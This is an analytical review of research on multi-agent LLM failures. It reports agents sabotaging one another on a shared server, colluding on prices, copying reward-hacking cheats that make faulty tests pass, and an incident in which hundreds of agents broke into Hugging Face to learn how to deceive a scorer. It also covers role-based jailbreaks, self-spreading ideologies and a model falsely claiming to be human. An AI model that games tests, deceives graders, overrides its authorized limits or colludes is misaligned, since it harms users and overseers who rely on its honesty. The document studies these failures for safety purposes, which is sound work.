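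When Lu and colleagues put a model into various roles and then asked a harmful question, the rate of harmful answers correlated moderately with distance from the usual assistant character (0.39 to 0.52). Replies close to that character were very rarely harmful. Leaving it does not always cause harm, though. A model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but only the demon gives many harmful answers.

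The researchers then tried to hold the character in place with a method they call activation capping. At several layers of the network, they applied this rule to every token:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

$\tau$ is the lowest position on the axis that the rule allows. If $\tau$ is 5 and $v$ has length 1, activations at position 7 stay as they are because the minimum in the rule is 0. For activations at position 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds $2v$ and moves them up to 5. In the best settings, $\tau$ was near the assistant's typical position, and the rule was applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80.

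Capping removed nearly 60% of harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get around the model's training. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. In one conversation, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In a replay of that conversation, the capped version gave measured answers and suggested healthier behaviour. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, so they do not show how a partner would have responded to the better replies. The three models were well behind frontier models in capability, and none reasoned before answering.

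Even a perfect version of this method might not prevent the loops described earlier. The two copies of GPT-5.2 that drafted plans for no one were behaving very much like assistants, and so were the pairs of Claudes that kept thanking each other and saying goodbye. A steady character can keep a model from adopting a different one, but some of its habits may only work when the other party has different habits.

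### A habit that interrupts the loop

Some habits might help, such as changing the subject. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between two instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were told they were talking with another AI system and could choose the topic. For seven messages they examined their own way of talking. In the eighth, one instance said the exchange had become "almost too comfortable" and proposed writing a story about something other than themselves.

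The author regenerated that message five times. In the two runs where the models reasoned before replying, they again moved on to a joint creative project. In two of the three runs without reasoning, they did so a little later. In the third, they grew more and more intense until they declared that they had been conscious together.

In the gain model, a change of subject plays the same role as the person who halves the deviation. The effect did not last in the original conversation. Once the story was finished, the instances thanked each other and ended up exchanging single dots. The habit failed differently in one of Claude Haiku's debates with itself, about New Year's resolutions. Haiku repeatedly interrupted the pattern of the conversation, and the interruptions became the new pattern.

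The post's author wondered whether training against sycophancy was responsible. Two models that keep affirming each other's ideas somewhat resemble an assistant flattering a user, so human-facing training against flattery might carry over to conversations between models. But the author also had doubts, because the models did not mention flattery in their written reasoning and were just as agreeable while writing the story. Another guess was that practice in programming had taught Sonnet 4.5 to abandon an approach that wasn't working, which would be a case of training carrying over from tasks to conversation. Nobody has tested either explanation.

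Readers' questions led the author to try other models from the eighth message onwards, once for each combination:

- Kimi K2, in place of one Claude, also announced that it would break the pattern. It then set stricter and stricter word games, until the two models were exchanging palindromes.
- GPT-4o, in the same place, continued as before. The remaining Claude proposed a new project in its second reply.
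- Two instances of GPT-4o never changed direction and kept extending a metaphor about a tapestry.

Kimi's behaviour suggests the first seven messages, in which the Claudes had already remarked on each other's repetitive habits, helped prompt the change, but GPT-4o's suggests they were not enough on their own. Both conclusions are tentative because each combination was run only once. The test with Kimi also weakens the link to sycophancy, since the change of subject did not require Claude's particular training.

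### What would count as carrying over

A model can have a steady character without behaving identically with every partner. People of steady character speak differently to a child and to a colleague, but they are honest with both. Gemini's adoption of Haiku's reflective style is therefore compatible with a steady character, but an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 showed a failure of character when it falsely claimed to be human in a self-conversation.

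A fairer test would measure a behaviour that matters, such as making false claims or abandoning a task, in the same model at the same point in many conversations. The model's character carries over if replacing its human conversation partner with another model changes the behaviour no more than replacing that person with someone else. This should also hold late in a conversation, since drift may take many turns to appear.

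The evidence for a steady character is partial. Grok readily disagreed and Haiku commented on the conversation even when their partners changed, so models do bring recognisable traits with them. But Ko and Geiping used only AI partners, and they measured style and opinion more than conduct. Models also played the users in the main conversations in *The Assistant Axis*, and Lu and colleagues call for repeating the work with people.

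## Identical agents in markets and on shared servers

Agents that set prices, edit files or start programs can form a feedback loop through their actions as well as their words, because each action changes the situation the other agents respond to. This makes the cause of a failure harder to identify, since copies of one model may also act alike without influencing each other.

### A bias that no single agent shows

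In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five games. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group.

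The groups settled on a single letter when they had ten to choose from, and with three of the four models they did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed on one. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, but the groups mostly settled on M.

| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
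| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%, even with 5,000 to 10,000 samples per model. Unlike the Llama results, Claude's 26 groups out of 40 could also be due to chance, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The preference for M appears only once agents have a history. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeat a letter that has just matched and switch after a mismatch, and they still favour neither letter in their second game. After two mismatches, an agent that has just seen its partner choose M chooses M 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chooses Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents choose M 56% of the time in their third game. That puts more Ms into other agents' histories,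 which makes those agents more likely to choose M too.

Preference training doesn't seem to be the source of this bias. When Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3.1 two random strings, its preference for one of them rose from 50.6% in the first game to 63% in the second.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that models recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Most models they asked identified the game. Flint Ashery and colleagues, in a *Reply* (2025), pointed out that the models assumed they had a single partner, so knowing the game would not explain agreement across a whole group. Knowing the game also doesn't explain why a group would settle on M rather than Q, and this collective bias is the result relevant to the argument about gain.

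The bias also depends on group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted models' choice probabilities for every possible history and used them to simulate larger groups. Llama agents choosing alone preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With another pair of words, copies of GPT-4o settled on the favoured one in 63% of runs when the group was small and in every run when it was very large. A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effect averages out in a large one, so the copies settle on the word they all tend to prefer.

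### Majorities that hold their members

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked when a group can stay on the side its members don't prefer. They showed an agent the current opinions of the whole group, asked which of two opinions it supported, updated the list and moved on to another agent. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the answers:

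$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\}$$

$P$ is the probability of choosing the first opinion, and $m$ is the group's balance, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). $h$ is the model's own bias, and $\beta$ is how strongly it follows the majority. With no bias and a nearly even group, the expected balance of the next answer is about $\beta m$, so $\beta$ is the gain.

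Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 95% of the group already holds the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 4% of the time, and about 96% of the group continues to hold the second opinion even though its members would otherwise prefer the first. At this $\beta$, a group can get stuck like this if the bias $h$ is below about 0.27.

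For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the opinion it usually opposes, and for ChatGPT about 30% did. Gemma groups always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however they started. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, but they mean only that the group opposes its own usual preference. The groups also needed a push to get stuck, such as a large starting majority. In one run, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined 50 ordinary ones, and the ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the 35 had left. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a loop can hold a deviation in place than that a deviation can grow from almost nothing.

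### Feedback and correlation

Both of these experiments involve feedback, in which one agent's action changes what another does. Copies can also fail together through correlation, when they independently make the same choice because they share the same network and similar instructions. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing one agent's action and checking whether the other's behaviour changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "dynamic" from a "structural" pathway to false agreement. Only evidence of feedback directly supports the argument that a tendency grows from one turn to the next.

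*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured correlation without any feedback. The study asked 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as "Name a city", and did not let them communicate. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time and people only 3.5%. Raising the temperature or pairing different models reduced the matches, but people remained better at giving different answers.

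Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on experiments with groups of Claude agents, describes similar coincidences. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created code branches with the same name.

Coincidences like these can overload a shared resource. If each of $n$ agents uses it with probability $p$, and any two agents' choices have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the number of users is

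$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

If 100 agents each decide independently whether to use a resource, with probability $p = 0.5$, the number using it at once has a standard deviation of 5 and exceeds 60 only about 2% of the time. A pairwise correlation of 0.2 between their choices raises the standard deviation to about 23. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) treats unpredictability as a safety mechanism because agents that reason alike about the same history tend to use the resource at the same time.

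### The job queue

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

Correlation explains much of this, because an agent that has to get jobs through a crowded queue will probably ask repeatedly, and its copies will probably do the same. Ten programs each asking 30 times a second would reach the total of 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours, without any escalation. Feedback may have added to the problem, since each agent's requests made the queue more crowded and gave the others a reason to ask more often. To measure this feedback, Anthropic would have to vary the traffic one agent faces and see whether its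 request rate rises with it.

Correlation and feedback can also combine. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, describes agents whose similar errors change a shared state, so the errors compound over time. The instructions also contributed to the queue's collapse, because they gave the agents jobs to push through but no way to agree on turns.

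### Prices

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and customers favour lower prices. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk over a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Models have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses.

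The agents negotiated the price floors, so that agreement is clearly feedback. The matching prices are harder to interpret because copies might choose the same price independently, and competition also drives sellers towards equal prices. The sustained high prices are what need explaining.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted sellers to maximise it over a short one.

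| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Similarity is not enough to keep prices high, because two short-sighted sellers are as alike as two patient ones and don't do it. It isn't necessary either, because a larger and a smaller model together kept prices 21% above the competitive level. The instructions made a big difference, and in a further test, telling GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion also affected their behaviour.

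In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), sellers behaved as if they expected rivals to punish a price cut, which is a form of feedback. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested this more directly in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) by changing what sellers could see. Prices stayed high when each seller saw its rival's past prices in full. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change, though individual runs varied widely. If the copies were only making the same choice independently, they should not have needed to see each other's prices to keep their own high.

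Bichler and colleagues also paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step otherwise. From the third period on, the model matched the rule's price. A tie counted as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum in period 21. This was a single run, but correlation between copies cannot explain the result, because the rule isn't a language model. When a learning algorithm consistently undercut the model, the model gave up its high price after about 200 periods, and both prices fell.

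The pricing experiments are good evidence of feedback but weaker evidence that preference training left a hidden flaw, because high prices follow from the instruction to make a profit. Human sellers also collude to make a profit.

### The migration conflict

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of the same model incompatible orders to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, within four hours. It did not tell them about one another. In every model Anthropic tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they escalated to sabotage.

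Anthropic ran this 120 times per model and sorted the outcomes into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all of them agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but some of these runs were less peaceful than that suggests, because one agent locked out the others before reversing what it had done.

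The instructions made a conflict almost certain, since the software could not end up in three languages. They didn't ask for sabotage, which grew through feedback as the agents responded to each other's interference. Correlation probably made the conflict worse, because all three copies misread the situation in the same way. Correlation may also have helped Mythos 5 end the conflict, since three copies are likely to find the same compromise reasonable.

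This experiment is Anthropic's closest to the argument about gain, because an agent working alone has no rival to sabotage. But it doesn't show that the rival had to be an AI. Anthropic could test that by replacing two of the agents with people who keep undoing the third agent's work, and checking whether that agent retaliates as strongly.

### Work with an outside check

Large groups of copies can also work together for hours without collapsing. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The group using Mythos Preview found flaws at a roughly constant rate and reached 266, while agents working independently found 21.

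The group also used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both methods covered, they found about the same number of flaws per token. The experiment shows that the agents could keep producing results through a long conversation, but not that talking made them more efficient.

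A larger example came in November 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. No researcher directed the work. The agents had 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. They also had 47 proved lemmas from the first computer-checked proof. That proof had taken 11 days and 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

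The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared project. A proof with a gap would fail no matter how confident or enthusiastic the agents' messages were.

A check like this damps a loop by stopping errors before other agents build on them. Suppose each false result that the group accepts leads to three more false results. If the checker rejects a share $c$ of these, the gain is

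$$g = 3(1-c)$$

which is below 1 when the checker catches more than two-thirds of the errors. At 90% the gain is 0.3, and errors die out quickly. But the average can mislead. If the missed 10% are all errors of one kind, which the checker accepts every time, errors of that kind still have a gain of 3.

A language model used as an arbiter offers less protection than Lean because it can make the same errors as the agents it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with each other more than with the correct answers, especially when they come from the same company. Lean doesn't share these errors, but it checks only whether a proof is valid. Neither kind of check stops agents from duplicating work or thanking each other endlessly, and agents can also learn from each other how to cheat a check.

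These two successes also don't prove that the checks were responsible, because nobody repeated the work without them. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the work. A platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof solved that problem. Checks on results probably need to be combined with a reliable shared record, at least when agents depend on each other's work.

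### Whether aligned individuals make a well-behaved group

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally follow from greater intelligence or from alignment at the individual level. Its older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 support this, since Anthropic had trained them to behave well with people and their copies still fought over a server. The naming game is a milder example, because tests of individual agents did not reveal what the group would do.

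The differences between models make the conclusion less certain. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so that the facts they all knew favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. Anthropic reports that performance on this task rises with intelligence. Together with the 98% figure for truces, this suggests either that general ability does help groups or that Anthropic trained its newer models differently in some relevant way. The published results can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in both ability and training.

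Progress was also uneven. When groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. Anthropic did not report a comparison of equally capable models that differ in how well they behave with people, which would directly test the role of individual alignment.

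Coordination is also not always what people want. The sellers who agreed on price floors coordinated successfully, but at their customers' expense. In several migration runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a performance contest, and the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its language. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

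## How cheating spreads from one agent to another

Agents that sabotage each other or agree on prices are reacting to what other agents do to them. An agent may also change its behaviour just because it has seen another agent's work. This matters for reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Developers mostly test for reward hacking one agent at a time, and such tests would not reveal whether an agent copies other agents' cheats.

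*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that looked for that habit in 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design, sample size and predictions before running it.

### A test that no honest program can pass

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the test. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that deliberately returned the wrong answer. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of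 the time when working alone.

In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing another agent cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that led one agent to cheat would be likely to lead the others to cheat anyway. In later experiments, Vaid prepared the records in advance and changed one feature at a time. The table shows how many agents cheated.

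| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, so these differences are causal. But 44% of luna agents cheated without seeing a cheat, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents without teammates, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. The first cheats in a team therefore came mostly from that sentence, and the presence of other agents had little effect.

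Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So not every language model copies cheats, though this result may not hold for all Claude models or all tasks. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. This only hints that models are especially influenced by each other's work, because the two kinds of code may also have differed in quality.

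### Why rejecting a cheat helped little

Vaid expected acceptance to drive the copying, and it did matter. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

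Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may work as permission, which agents often cited in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents how to cheat, since it includes code that passes a test no correct program can pass. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Seeing the method has some effect by itself. When agents working alone saw a successful cheat with no author or label, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

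The labelling rule may be another reason. Honest programs failed the faulty test, so the software labelled them "rejected" too. An agent reading the record could not tell from that label which programs were cheats.

Warnings worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. In teams whose record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

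The effect also carried over to the next problem. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. So the influence lay mostly in the conversation, as it must when the model's weights don't change.

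Something similar happened in a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a flaw in the grader, and software added that agent's accepted proofs to a shared library. Other agents looked in the library for good technique and found fraudulent proofs. Vaid notes that some agents reported the cheating but could not stop it.

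### New cheaters per cheater

Epidemiologists describe contagion with a reproduction number $R$, the average number of new cases that one case causes. Like the gain, it has to be above 1 for growth, but it counts agents instead of measuring a deviation in a text. For cheating, a simple version is

$$R = c\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $c$ is the number of agents who see the cheat, $p_1$ the probability that an agent cheats after seeing it, and $p_0$ the probability without it. In a team of 16 luna agents that share a record, one accepted cheat reaches 15 others, which gives 15 × (0.96 − 0.44) = 7.8 additional cheaters. The size of the audience matters as much as the strength of the influence, so a record that everyone reads is an efficient way to spread a cheat.

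Vaid tested how cheating spreads when agents see less of each other's work. Each network had 256 agents, and each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Vaid planted one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code, which left 191 free to choose. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

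If exposure caused all of that growth, $R$ would be the cube root of 30/11, or 1.4. But most of the first 11% cheated without having seen a cheat, because the planted cheater had at most six neighbours among the 191, or 3%. They may have reacted to honest neighbours whose code kept failing. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

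Let $s$ be the share of agents who start cheating in each round for such reasons. The share of cheaters $x$ then follows

$$x(t+1) = R\,x(t) + s$$

which is the earlier equation for a loop in which every reply adds a little of the tendency. The table shows which $R$ would turn 11% into 30% in three rounds.

| Share who start without a cheating neighbour, per round | $R$ |
|---|---|
| None after the first round | 1.40 |
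| 2% | 1.27 |
| 11% | 0.75 |

In the last case, cheating would level off at 44% even though each cheater causes fewer than one other agent to cheat. Vaid reports a 2% cheating rate among agents without a cheating neighbour, which suggests that each cheater causes slightly more than one other agent to cheat. But the 2% is an average, and the rate was evidently higher in the first round.

The calculation behind all three values assumes that $R$ stays constant as the number of honest agents shrinks and that every cheater has the same influence. It also counts an agent that cheats twice in a row as having caused its own second cheat. $R$ depends on the task as much as on the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, although a planted cheater was present there too.

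### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents cheated together without an experimenter planting anything. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specified weakness in some software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

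On July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Eventually, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

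The agents soon worked out the hidden strings illegitimately, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. Instead, hundreds of them cooperated to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They came to believe that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, might hold useful clues. About 700 agents helped break into its systems before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

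Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. METR found that they joined in because they thought the research would help the whole board and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent reasoned that it could try some credentials because the board had not prohibited it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that stopped because it thought an action was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. The message had much the same effect as Vaid's "accepted" label, although its sender had no more authority than the agent that obeyed it.

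Some agents called the break-in unethical and took no part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person.

### Whether the board made cheats or attracted them

The incident looks like feedback, but selection could produce a similar pattern. An agent already trying to cheat searches in unusual places, so it is more likely to find the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* takes this possibility seriously, suggesting that the agents may have been easy to influence because the board helped justify what they were already doing.

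There is strong evidence that selection determined which agents reached the board. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. METR also found that the agents who discovered the board had usually received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

Agents also set up such boards without learning to do so from other agents. They had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and OpenAI erased an earlier board in early July while repairing the system that hosted it. By July 8, new agents with no memory of that board had started another. This suggests that the agents share the habit because they run on the same model, and OpenAI thinks it came from training agents to work together.

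Selection has a harder time explaining what the agents did after they arrived. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were taking part when one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, and within hours more than 90% were. The group was fixed, so the rise cannot come from new cheaters finding the board. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks and could benefit only the others, which a wish to cheat on their own tasks does not explain.

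Some of this influence was simply information. An agent that already wanted to cheat may have joined because it learned of a new opportunity, without caring whether its peers approved. To separate these influences, an investigator would have to check how many agents with the same impossible tasks attacked outside systems without ever finding the board. METR could not make this comparison, because its data covered only agents that had used the board. It also delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and warned that their summaries might be too charitable.

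The agents also ran without the monitoring, system prompts and classifiers that OpenAI uses in its public products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often deployed models would do this, but better evidence that agents which have begun to cheat can lead each other far beyond what their tasks required.

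### Ideas designed to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a more deliberate kind of spread. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an agent pass it on to others. They gave one agent an ideology to spread, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people, and used a language model to revise the wording over many generations until the ideology spread well.

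In teams of six programming agents, the harmless ideas spread more easily than the harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5 to another kind of virus, which told agents to carry out a particular action.

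A second experiment connected agents in pairs and erased each agent's conversation afterwards, leaving only its files. If an infected agent passes the idea on with probability $p$ at each meeting, it has to meet more than $1/p$ agents for the idea to spread exponentially, which is the condition $R > 1$ again. Agents that had stored an action virus in the file holding their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings would be enough. Agents that had stored it in other files passed it on in only 17%, so they would need six meetings.

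Ideas often changed as they spread, as in the telephone experiments. A message about America's dominance in technology turned into one about the importance of Linux computers. Agents passed on the weakened versions just as readily, so a high infection rate did not mean the original ideology had survived.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. A short paragraph warning agents about ideas that try to spread themselves gave near-total immunity, even against versions that had evolved to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files. Agents with a task were less likely to spread an idea, mostly because the work distracted them. The method also failed to produce a successful virus in an imitation of the AI forum Moltbook, where agents trusted messages less and other posts diluted their effect.

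This seems to conflict with Vaid's results, where most agents ignored a warning once a cheat had been accepted. The warning in *Mind Viruses* came earlier, in the warned agents' instructions from the start, but Vaid's agents also had a rule against cheating in their instructions, and most broke it. That rule prohibited an act, whereas the warning in *Mind Viruses* told agents to distrust a certain kind of message, and it is unclear how much this difference matters. When Vaid added a header stating that the record only described what teammates did and was for information only, 80% of gpt-4.1 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 86% without the header. But the header did not tell agents to distrust what they read. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying to 44%.

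### Harm without contagion

A group can also behave worse than its members even when no bad habit spreads among them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving more lives and staying within the budget.

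Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on this task did not predict its gap on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

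Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers working on separate modules were less likely than a single agent to test the whole system, notice that it would miss sick patients and try to fix it. The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the models. It shrank to 4 points among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

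That figure is less certain than it looks, because the three behaviours weren't randomly assigned and the AI judge that looked for them knew how each run had turned out. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The interventions are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average. When the manager also set out the safety requirements in a document, the gain rose to 32 points. Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably help. More communication among agents is evidently not enough if none of them has the job of checking the result.

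The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* all worked towards the same goals, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user. The agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes, and were compared with one coordinator serving all the users. With the shared budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

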